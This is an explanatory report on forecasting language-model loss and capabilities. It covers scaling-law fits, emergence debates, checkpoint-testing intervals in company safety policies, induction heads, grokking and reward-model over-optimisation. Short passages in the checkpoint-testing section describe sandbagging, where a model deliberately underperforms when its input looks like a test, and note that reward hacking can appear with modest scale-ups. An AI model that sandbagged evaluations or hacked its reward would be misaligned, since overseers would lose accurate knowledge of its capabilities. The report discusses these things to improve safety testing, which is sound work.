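L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the final loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict every next word. A/N^a is the extra loss due to the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss due to limited data. The exponents a and b set how fast these terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow.

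Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, refitted the formula to 240 of Hoffmann's runs and obtained

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, and its developers used about 20 tokens per parameter, or 1.4 trillion tokens. With these values the formula gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.974

This loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% on the correct next token. Doubling the number of parameters would shrink the middle term by 21% but lower the loss by only 0.017. Small reductions in loss therefore take a lot of compute, and a forecast must be accurate to the second or third decimal place to be useful.

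### How the first constants went wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues originally published different constants (E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.3392, b = 0.2849), which give a predicted loss for Chinchilla of 1.921, 0.053 lower. That difference is about three times the reduction in loss from doubling the number of parameters.

The error mattered more for planning. For a large compute budget, the original constants imply an optimal ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20. The lower figure matches the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and the results of their two other methods. A developer who trusted the original constants would have trained too small a model on too much data.

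Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to two mistakes. The fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the program stopped too early. Hoffmann's team confirmed this error. The published paper also rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The original paper contained warning signs. Its three methods disagreed, and it gave one exponent a confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs. They had to read the losses off the colours of dots in a published graph, so their own data were imperfect, but their fit was so much better that errors in those readings are unlikely to explain the difference.

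Many researchers find the best model size for each of several compute budgets by training models of different sizes at that budget and fitting a parabola to the results. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) finds systematic biases in this method and examines what happens when loss responds differently to parameters than to data. It traces some extrapolation errors to a poor choice of small models to train.

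A close fit to small training runs is weak evidence that a formula will predict a much larger run well. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, yet its errors far outside the fitted range were about three times as large as those within it. A newer formula cut the error for larger models by about two-thirds but was hardly better far outside that range.

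### How small the small runs can be

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested those laws on a model with 268 million. Earlier researchers had found models this small unreliable. The paper attributes this to poor tuning of the hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that developers choose before training.

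When the researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they could not find a scaling law. At 64 combinations it was visible but imprecise, and at 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much searching because few settings suit them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came close to the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. But small runs use very little compute. If a developer increases parameters and data together, one run with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 65,536 runs with 4 million.

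Tuning does not remove the statistical limit on extrapolation. Several independent estimates of the same law, each based on 128 runs at every size, agreed near the data but diverged further from it. This was mostly because they had different values for E, the loss that would remain at any scale. The small runs contain little information about E because their losses are still far above it.

This uncertainty can determine which of two designs looks better. The team compared two positions for a component called a normalisation layer. When each design had its own value of E, the fitted curves predicted that the older design would overtake the newer one at some size beyond those tested. When both shared one value, the newer design was predicted to stay ahead. The team preferred the newer design, partly because it did better near the tested sizes, where they had most reason to trust the curves.

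### GPT-4's forecasts

The best-known forecast of a large run appears in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI trained smaller models by the same method as GPT-4 and fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the training compute, c is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, and a and b are fitted constants. The small models used between 1,000 and 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and measured the loss on its own internal code, which was not in the training data. It described the forecast as highly accurate and published a graph, but did not state the size of the error.

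OpenAI also forecast a capability, the ability to write short Python programs in a benchmark called HumanEval. It used the average logarithm of the pass rate, which improves more regularly with compute than the pass rate itself:

−average of log(pass rate) = αC^−k

OpenAI excluded the 15 hardest problems, divided the rest into six groups by difficulty and recorded its forecasts of GPT-4's performance before training finished. It published the graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reported that forecasts for the other five groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest problems.

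This is good evidence that developers can forecast a capability across a thousandfold increase in compute, but OpenAI chose favourable conditions. A pass rate close to zero is difficult or impossible to estimate, so the method applied only to problems that every small model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts. Safety assessors often worry about tasks that no small model can do at all, and the method gives no forecast for those.

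The report also describes a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which a trend reversed. The task tests whether a model can judge a past decision without being misled by its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did much better, whereas extending the earlier trend would have led to a forecast of further decline.

### Why capability is harder to forecast than loss

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, the model must get every step right, and errors at different steps are independent. If the model has probability p of getting each step right, its probability of completing the task is p^20.

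| Accuracy per step | Chance of completing 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1% |
| 0.90 | 12% |
| 0.95 | 36% |
| 0.99 | 82% |

If a task takes 20 steps, all of which must be correct, and errors are independent, raising the accuracy per step from 0.90 to 0.95 roughly triples the success rate. Small errors in a forecast of accuracy per step are magnified in the same way. A forecaster who expects an accuracy per step of 0.95, give or take 0.01, can only say that the model will complete between 29% and 44% of the tasks.

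In real tasks, an agent may notice a mistake and repair it, which makes long tasks easier than the formula suggests, or one misunderstanding may spoil every later step. The forecaster therefore has to estimate how errors combine as well as how often they occur. Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so two models with the same loss may perform differently on a particular task if their developers trained them on different data.

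### The dispute over emergent capabilities

Wei and colleagues collected dozens of abilities that smaller models lacked and larger ones had, and called them emergent. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems over several orders of magnitude of compute, then their scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models rose in the same way at 68 billion. Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

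The size at which an ability appeared varied between models. GPT-3 scored above chance on MMLU at 175 billion parameters, but Chinchilla did so at 70 billion. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters as the Gopher model but used similar compute, so a threshold stated only in parameters would have misled a forecaster.

One of the cases involved a mistaken judgement. In the Word in Context test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance, and its developers suggested that the architecture or the training objective might be to blame. Google's PaLM, which had the same general design, later succeeded at 540 billion parameters. In most of the other cases, Wei and colleagues were looking back at results that nobody had tried to forecast.

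*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the sudden jumps came mainly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model has to get every digit of a sum right to earn any credit, steady progress on individual digits produces a steep rise in the score, as in the 20-step example. Over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer full marks or none.

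The researchers tested this on GPT-3 models. When they counted how many digits were wrong instead of requiring a perfect answer, performance improved smoothly with model size. They also wrote more test questions and found that even the small models sometimes got an answer completely right. A short test can easily miss these rare successes, because a model that succeeds on 0.5% of questions has a 61% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100.

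*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) gives three-digit addition scores that we can use to check the argument. Models with 6, 13 and 175 billion parameters scored 1%, 8% and 80%. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, those scores imply 22%, 43% and 93% accuracy per digit. Most of the apparent leap disappears, because the increase from 8% to 80% comes with a thirteenfold increase in size.

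However, this explanation doesn't cover every case. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested training checkpoints on MMLU and a similar Chinese test, C-Eval. They scored the models by the probability they gave to the right answer and by the Brier score, both of which reward small improvements. Performance still stayed flat until the pre-training loss fell below a certain value, then improved. Wei and colleagues had already pointed out that a lack of partial credit is at best an incomplete explanation, since it doesn't account for the sudden improvement in intermediate steps.

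Even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right, a forecaster who extrapolates from a smooth measure of partial progress still has to convert the result into a chance of full success. Someone who wants to know whether a model can complete a cyberattack cares about the whole attack, since half an attack may do no harm. An ability can appear suddenly on a pass-or-fail test and still be predictable from a finer measurement, so "emergent" is a poor synonym for "unpredictable".

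### Random seeds and the chance of acquiring a capability

Scaling curves usually contain one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained many copies of a model at each size with different random seeds, and found that some sudden jumps were due to chance.

In their main experiment, the researchers trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. They trained 200 copies at each size. At the smallest sizes, every copy failed. At somewhat larger sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed, with few in between. The share of successful copies then rose gradually with size. A researcher who trained only one copy per size would see a sudden jump wherever one copy failed and the next size up succeeded, but might see a smooth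 line with different random seeds.

One experiment tested this on a language model without repeating its pre-training. It reset some of the final layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, to random values, then trained the model further on news text mixed with MMLU questions, using 80 different random seeds. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the data, most copies scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format. At 10%, some copies scored near zero and others got at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25%. A model three times as large reached that score consistently when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the data.

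The split remained when the researchers scored the models by loss on the MMLU questions, so the all-or-nothing scoring that Schaeffer and colleagues blamed cannot explain the split. However, the copies' overall training losses formed a single smooth cluster, so a developer who watched only that loss could not have told which copies had learned the task. McCoy and colleagues found a similar pattern in their 100 copies of BERT, which scored almost identically on ordinary examples but very differently on harder sentences.

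A forecast for such a capability needs two parts. If q is the chance that a run acquires it, the average score over many runs is

average score = q × (score if acquired) + (1 − q) × (score if not)

Suppose 30% of runs learn a task and score 90%, while the rest score zero. The average is 27%, but no run will score close to that. A developer who can afford only one large run should report the 30% chance of success instead of the average.

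Scale sometimes determined whether models followed a rule consistently, but not which rule they followed. In a test on turning statements into questions, three-layer models scored around 70%. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied a different rule that also fitted the training examples.

These results come from small models and from partial retraining of larger ones. Nobody has trained 80 copies of a frontier model from scratch, so we don't know how often the most capable systems depend on luck in this way. Larger models succeeded more consistently in several experiments, which suggests that a capability well past its threshold is fairly safe to forecast. Forecasts are least certain near the threshold, where a warning would be most useful.

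### Early detection by fine-tuning

If a capability appears once the loss falls far enough, a developer may be able to make it appear earlier, in less capable models. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on examples of the task they wanted to forecast. With more fine-tuning data, less capable models began to do better than chance.

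The researchers modelled performance as staying flat while pre-training loss is high, then rising once the loss falls below a certain point. They fine-tuned many models on different amounts of data and fitted an "emergence law" for how that point shifts with the amount of data. They then extended the law to almost no fine-tuning data to estimate the loss at which an ordinary model, with just a few examples in its prompt, would begin to succeed. In some cases they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times more compute would have the capability.

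Fine-tuning small models gives a developer some warning of a capability, but far less than the thousandfold range of GPT-4's forecasts. It also requires someone to have thought of the capability and collected examples of it. If the capability is dangerous, fine-tuning would give the small models more of it, so developers would have to secure them too.

### Why recent studies disagree about benchmark forecasts

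*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 of them (39%) showed smooth, predictable improvement as loss fell. On the others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was very noisy or showed no trend.

Small changes in the set-up could also alter the result. Performance on the CommonsenseQA test rose and fell in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, although both groups used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of text for measuring loss could change which of two training datasets looked better.

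Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, were more optimistic. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters and predicted benchmark scores directly from compute, without predicting the loss first. Their formula was

−log Q = A/C^α

where Q is the accuracy, C the compute, and A and α constants fitted for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing counts as zero.

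This formula can produce what looks like emergence. Suppose accuracy is 20% at one level of compute and 40% at ten times as much. The formula then gives 59% and 74% for the next two tenfold increases. For two successive tenfold decreases from the starting point, it gives 6% and 0.7%. A graph of these scores would stay near zero, rise steeply, then gradually level off.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and tested it on runs with up to 6.7 times more compute. Across 12 benchmarks, the average error was 2.0 percentage points. The error was 0.5 points for SciQ, a science test, and 5.6 points for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Predicting the loss first and converting it into accuracy worked less well, because the errors from the two steps added up.

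The team also forecast how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem would succeed, with a relative error of about 8%. Forecasts for a single attempt can be falsely reassuring when a model will have many attempts.

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high the best results would be after other developers had improved a pre-trained model in many ways. They collected scores from about 7,000 model versions on six benchmarks. For each benchmark, they drew a curve that 98% of the scores should fall below at any given level of pre-training compute, then checked whether models from the next period stayed below it.

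On four of the six benchmarks, the share of later models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, too many later models scored above the curve. The error averaged 2.2 points across all six benchmarks, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. Including compute therefore improves this forecast, but by less than one might expect from looking at the curves.

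| Study | Forecast | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lourie and colleagues, 2025 | Task performance from loss | 46 tasks, several training datasets | Smooth trend on 18 tasks |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Accuracy from compute | 12 benchmarks, up to 6.7 times more compute | Average error of 2.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Highest likely score from pre-training compute | Later models within the same range of compute | Stable on 4 of 6 benchmarks |
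| *Small-Scale Experiments* | Loss from model size and data | From at most 34 million parameters to 268 million | Accurate after extensive tuning |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted as success. Lourie and colleagues looked for a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so they classed a sudden S-shaped rise as irregular. Krajewski and colleagues chose a formula that can follow such a rise. They also kept the training method consistent, used popular benchmarks and excluded from the fit any runs that scored less than five points above guessing. A forecaster can do all this for a planned model, but only for capabilities that the small models already show.

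The 39% figure is therefore the share of a particular set of tasks that followed a particular kind of trend, not the chance that a capability forecast will be right. The two-point average error applies to a modest increase in compute on familiar tests, so it doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be for a thousandfold increase.

The 2026 work on small models helps reconcile the findings. If developers keep the training data the same, models with equal loss tend to have similar capabilities, even when their architectures differ. Developers can therefore judge which of two architectures is better by comparing their losses, without forecasting any capability. This relationship does not hold when the data changes, and the studies in which trends reversed often involved different data.

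### Forecasting reinforcement learning

OpenAI found that the pre-trained GPT-4 model did as well on average on multiple-choice exam questions as the version further trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

Pre-training performance alone no longer predicts final performance on every kind of task. Zhang and colleagues found that pre-trained models already scored close to the best later versions on tests of knowledge, but well below them on mathematics and on following instructions. Larger pre-trained models also sometimes scored lower than smaller ones. A forecast based on pre-training alone may therefore be reasonable for knowledge but much too low for mathematics. As later training methods improve, the best mathematics scores can also keep rising at the same pre-training compute.

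Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted scaling curves to reinforcement learning itself. Instead of the loss, they tracked the share of held-out problems that the model solved. Because this share cannot exceed 100%, they used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R_0 + (R_max − R_0) / (1 + (C_half/C)^s)

R_0 is the share solved at the start, R_max the level at which progress stops, C_half the compute needed for half of the total gain, and s the steepness of the rise. A curve fitted to the first half of the longest run, which took 100,000 hours of processor time, accurately predicted the second half.

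In these experiments, some changes to the training method raised R_max, while others only made the model reach it sooner. A method that is ahead early in training can therefore finish behind. The forecast also covered only a doubling of compute within one run, on problems similar to those in training. A developer would need separate evidence that the model's other capabilities follow the same curve.

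### A dated forecast for 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published forecasts for the beginning of 2026 in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. They used the results of models that companies had already released rather than training small models. They compared six methods on past data from 38 models, then used one with two steps. It first used a model's release date to predict its Elo score, a rating based on people's head-to-head comparisons of models, and then converted that into a benchmark score.

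On SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the bug-fixing benchmark described earlier, they forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of the problems and that agents whose developers had made little effort to get the best out of the model would solve 54%.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) among the milestones on this benchmark. Anthropic reported scores of 49% for the first and 80.9% for the second, which was among the best results at the turn of the year. The forecast for the best agents was therefore about six points too high, but still far closer than a forecast of no further progress would have been. The 54% forecast is harder to check against company announcements, because companies have a strong incentive to get good scores out of their own models.

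A miss of six points is respectable for a forecast made almost a year ahead, though one result can't show how reliable the method is. The forecast was too high for the best agents, although Pimpale and colleagues had reasonably warned that it might be too low because it did not allow for recent models that do more computation while working on an answer.

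## Testing during training and choosing when a run is finished

Once a large training run has started, developers can check their forecasts by testing some of the saved checkpoints and comparing the scores with those they predicted from the small runs. If a score falls outside the expected range, they learn of a flaw in the data, the training method or the forecast while there is still time to act. The same tests help them decide when to stop training.

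A checkpoint from the middle of pre-training only continues text, so testers first fine-tune a copy briefly to follow instructions and use tools, and connect it to a scaffold. They then give it several attempts at each task and score the results. This takes time and skilled staff, so several companies start with automated tests that need less of both, and run the full assessment only on models that do well. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of twelve companies' policies by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, describes this approach at Microsoft, Meta and G42. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act also asks developers to run light tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development.

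### What a checkpoint test can miss

A low score may mean that the checkpoint lacks the capability or that the testers failed to elicit it. Scores depend on the prompts, the tools and the number of attempts. Differences in elicitation account for the 33-point gap between Pimpale and colleagues' two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified.

Safety training can also hide a capability. A model that refuses to help with cyberattacks scores zero on a test of them, but someone may later find a prompt that bypasses the refusal, or steal the parameters and train the refusal away. Anthropic's policy therefore called for testing versions without such safety training and with at least basic fine-tuning to reduce refusals.

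Fine-tuning a model after the test can bring out further abilities, as it did in Snell and colleagues' experiments. SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, wrote in its comments on OpenAI's first safety framework that within a year of a model's release, methods for improving it will probably be better than any the testers used. In its later framework, OpenAI treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

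A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse than it could. Better prompts may not raise its score, but fine-tuning it on the task sometimes will, because training pushes it towards right answers whatever the reason for the earlier wrong ones. The EU code asks developers to minimise the risk of sandbagging, but a low score doesn't directly show that a model is doing it.

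Developers can make this problem worse by how they respond to a bad result. SaferAI considers a developer who finds a dangerous capability, returns to the previous checkpoint, changes the data and repeats this until the model passes. This procedure selects for any model that scores below the limit, including one that does worse in tests than in real use. A developer who does this needs a new test for the final version.

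### How far apart tests can safely be

Companies have often set the interval between tests in effective compute, which counts improvements in training methods as extra compute. In its first framework, OpenAI aimed to test at every twofold increase, while Anthropic set its threshold at fourfold.

Either interval may be adequate for a capability that improves smoothly. In the last section's example, accuracy rises from 20% to 40% with ten times more compute, and on the same curve it reaches about 26% after a twofold increase and 32% after a fourfold one. A developer who tests at fourfold intervals would need a safety margin of at least 12 points below any threshold, plus an allowance for error in the test and the forecast.

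The main argument for testing at shorter intervals is that models can change abruptly. SaferAI preferred OpenAI's rule because the ability to learn from context had emerged over a fivefold increase in compute, so another ability might emerge over a threefold increase or less. Pan and colleagues found in 2022 that enlarging a model by as little as 30% could lead to reward hacking. A test at every doubling could easily miss this until well after it began.

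Testing at equal ratios of compute also leaves long gaps between tests late in a run. If a run uses compute at a constant rate for 100 days and developers test each time the total doubles, their last four tests fall on days 12.5, 25, 50 and 100. If they test only each time it quadruples, they run no tests between day 25 and day 100. A rule based on compute therefore also needs a limit on the number of days between tests, especially if the company will use the model internally as soon as training ends.

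These were the rules of five companies in December 2025, according to METR:

| Company | When it tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | Full assessment after a fourfold rise in effective compute, or after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of bringing out capabilities |
| OpenAI (version 2) | Before deployment, and at a chosen checkpoint if its forecasts suggest a severe risk during development |
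| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | At various points, for example when a pre-training or later training run ends |
| Microsoft | During pre-training, after it, before deployment and at least every six months |
| Naver | Every three months, or sooner if performance rises sixfold |

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 in February 2026, so the fourfold rule may no longer describe its practice. OpenAI had already replaced its twofold rule with a checkpoint that it chooses itself. OpenAI can now test where it forecasts the most risk, but outsiders can no longer tell from the policy whether a test is overdue. The timing of tests also now depends on forecasts that the tests are supposed to check.

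### Induction heads: an abrupt change in language models

To decide how often to test a model during training, developers need to know how fast it can change. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied one of the best-documented abrupt changes by following 34 language models through training.

A language model contains many attention heads, components that let it use earlier tokens when predicting the next one. An induction head continues patterns that appeared earlier in the same text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it locates the "sat" that followed the first "cat" and makes the model more likely to predict "sat" again. This takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head records at each position which token came before, and the later head uses those records to find the position that followed "cat".

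The researchers measured how much context helped the models by comparing their loss on the 500th token of a text with their loss on the 50th. Early in training, the difference was less than 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to roughly 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the probability a model typically gives the right token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Models of very different sizes reached about the same value, but models with only one layer never did.

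The change was visible in individual predictions. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, the models became better at finishing "Dursleys" when the name had already appeared several times, but worse at predicting "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed the earlier instances of "Mrs".

To find induction heads, the researchers scored every attention head on how well it located the earlier occurrence in repeated random text. The scores rose during the same part of training as the ability to use context. In small models, removing these heads greatly reduced that ability. When the researchers changed the architecture so that one layer could do what normally takes two, one-layer models gained the ability as well. The evidence that induction heads cause the improvement is therefore strong for small models, but for large models it is a correlation based on only 15 checkpoints per model.

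The internal score rose together with the ability, so it can explain a sudden improvement but gave forecasters no advance notice of it. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) found the same timing in a simpler setting, where the loss fell suddenly to near zero as the heads formed.

The window also affects how often to test. For a model of fixed size, going from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens doubles the compute, so tests at every doubling of compute would catch the model during the change or at its edge, while tests at every quadrupling could miss it. In large models, the window falls in the first 1 or 2% of training, so a developer who starts testing a quarter of the way through will not see the jump.

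It may be possible to forecast when abilities will emerge during training. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed a simplified model in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* and found that the time until an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length, so doubling the length would make emergence take about four times as long. If similar rules hold for abilities in real models, developers could fit them in small runs, as they fit scaling laws for loss.

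### Delayed generalisation: an internal measure that moved first

In a second kind of abrupt change, a network learns its training examples and much later begins to succeed on new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues discovered this in small networks trained on arithmetic tables and named it grokking (*Grokking*, 2022). Their best-known example is division modulo 97, a form of division that uses only the whole numbers from 0 to 96. A network trained on half of the table got nearly all of the training examples right within 1,000 steps. It got very few of the other half right until about step 100,000 and took nearly a million steps to master them.

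A developer who stopped when the test score had been flat for 50,000 steps would have kept a network that had only memorised its examples. Training for longer does not always help, however, because the networks never learned some of the other operations within the steps allowed. The delay also depended heavily on the amount of data. On one task, when the training set held 25 to 30% of the table, removing 1% of the data increased the typical time needed by 40 to 50%.

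In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens inside the network during the delay. They trained a one-layer network to add modulo 113, which means the count restarts at 0 on reaching 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network was trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

The finished network treats addition as rotation. It represents each number as an angle around a circle, adds the angles of the two inputs and compares the total with the angle of every possible answer. Its score for an answer *c* to the sum *a* + *b* is roughly a weighted sum of terms of the form

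cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

The network uses five values of *k*, called key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the right answer. A wrong answer may come close to 1 at one frequency but will usually score lower at others. When the researchers removed the key frequencies, the network did no better than chance. When they removed nearly everything else instead, its performance improved slightly.

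They then calculated two new measures for the earlier checkpoints. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies from the network's output and measured the loss on the training examples. This shows how well the network does from memory alone. For the restricted loss, they kept only the key frequencies, which shows how well the rotation method works on its own.

| Training epochs | Inside the network | Test loss |
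|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Excluded loss falls as the network memorises | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss begins to fall | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Restricted loss keeps falling and the network sheds its memorised answers | Drops suddenly |

The excluded loss began to rise about 8,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before the test loss dropped. The network had been developing the new method throughout the apparent standstill, and the test loss dropped only when the network stopped relying on memorization.

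The internal measure clearly moved before the test score here, but the researchers found this in hindsight, because they had to analyse the finished network to learn which frequencies to follow. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes this as the usual procedure, in which researchers derive a measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. A developer in the middle of a first run would not know what to measure. Nanda and colleagues also could not predict when the jump would come.

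One of their simpler measures, the sum of the squared parameters, can be calculated without knowing the mechanism. It fell steadily during the standstill. The training rule included weight decay, which constantly shrinks the parameters, and the rotation method works with smaller parameters than memorising does. A falling sum therefore suggests that the network is still changing in an important way, but it does not show what the network is learning or whether the result will be welcome.

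This explanation has led to successful predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recounts that Varma and colleagues described grokking as a competition between memorising and general methods. They predicted from this that a network that had learned a general method could lose it after further training on too little data, and they confirmed the prediction. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced delayed generalisation in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Delayed generalisation is therefore not limited to arithmetic, although the researchers in these experiments set out to produce it.

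### What singular learning theory measures

A more general warning sign would have to work without anyone knowing the mechanism beforehand. One candidate is the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe. It measures how precisely a network's parameters have to be set to achieve its current loss.

The nearby parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount ε of the minimum form a region whose volume shrinks in proportion to ε^λ as ε shrinks, up to a slowly changing factor. With two parameters *x* and *y* and a loss of *x*² + *y*², the region is a disc with area πε, so λ is 1. If the loss is just *x*², changing *y* doesn't affect the loss and the region is a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if the data fix them all, and lower if some can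 vary freely. A lower λ means a simpler solution in this sense.

The theory can explain why learning might proceed in jumps. In an idealised form of learning called Bayesian learning, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

*n* × loss + λ ln *n*

where *n* is the number of training examples. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one but a λ that is 10 higher. With 5,000 examples, the simple solution wins, because the saving in loss is worth 50 and the extra complexity costs 85. With 10,000 examples, the saving is worth 100 and the cost is 92, so the complex solution wins. The preferred solution changes abruptly although the data grow steadily. If two solutions have the same loss, the simpler one always wins, which is how *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) approaches delayed generalisation.

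Ordinary training is not Bayesian learning. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but that its connection to the stages of ordinary training is still a conjecture.

The coefficient has nevertheless helped researchers find stages in small language models. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) lists five that Hoogland and colleagues identified. The model first learns common pairs of tokens, then longer patterns, some with gaps. Next it forms heads that record the previous token, and then induction heads. The researchers recognised a fifth stage but could not determine what mainly changed in it. A developer who saw such a signal in a large model would know that something had changed but would still have to find out what to test.

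### Early signs in larger models

As of 2026, there seems to be no published case of an internal signal like this giving advance warning of a new ability in a frontier model. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) describes two of the difficulties. Researchers have few independently identified mechanisms in large models to check a signal against. The coefficient may also add little to simpler measurements of how steeply the loss rises around the current parameters, and researchers can find out only by computing both.

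Outward signs have a more promising record. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) tracked the length of models' written reasoning on mathematics, logic and coding tasks during training. The models, among them Phi-4-reasoning, began to reason about a task before their accuracy improved. After accuracy had risen, the reasoning became shorter while accuracy held steady. A developer can easily measure the length of reasoning at every checkpoint. But longer reasoning is a useful warning only if better answers usually follow, so a developer also needs to count the cases in which they don't.

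Some changes also follow a regular order. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that models' predictions first depend mostly on how common each word is, then increasingly on which five-word sequences are common. If more complex abilities also appear in a consistent order, small runs could show developers what to test for next. That is still an open question, since these early phases concern simple word statistics.

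### Over-optimisation

Delayed generalisation can make a run look finished too soon. In reinforcement learning, a run often looks as if it is still improving when it isn't, because the score keeps rising after the model has begun to get worse. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a reward model to predict which response a person would prefer. They then train the language model to earn high scores from the reward model. This score is a proxy score, because it stands in for what people actually prefer. Training the language model to raise the proxy score past the point where its responses start to get worse is called over-optimisation.

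Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the true measure of quality. They then used its comparisons of pairs of responses to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. As they optimised against a small model's score, the gold score first rose and later fell.

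One of their questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the small reward model chose from 10 responses, it picked "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. When it chose from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. The proxy score rose to 0.90 and the gold score fell to −0.34. The larger set of responses was more likely to include one that the reward model badly overrated.

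This method of choosing the highest-scoring of *n* responses is called best-of-*n* selection. It leaves the parameters alone but changes which responses users see. Gao and colleagues measured the size of that change with the KL divergence, the average logarithm of how much more likely a chosen response has become than it was at the start. For best-of-*n* selection it is

KL = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

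They defined a distance *d* as the square root of the KL divergence and found that true quality follows

quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

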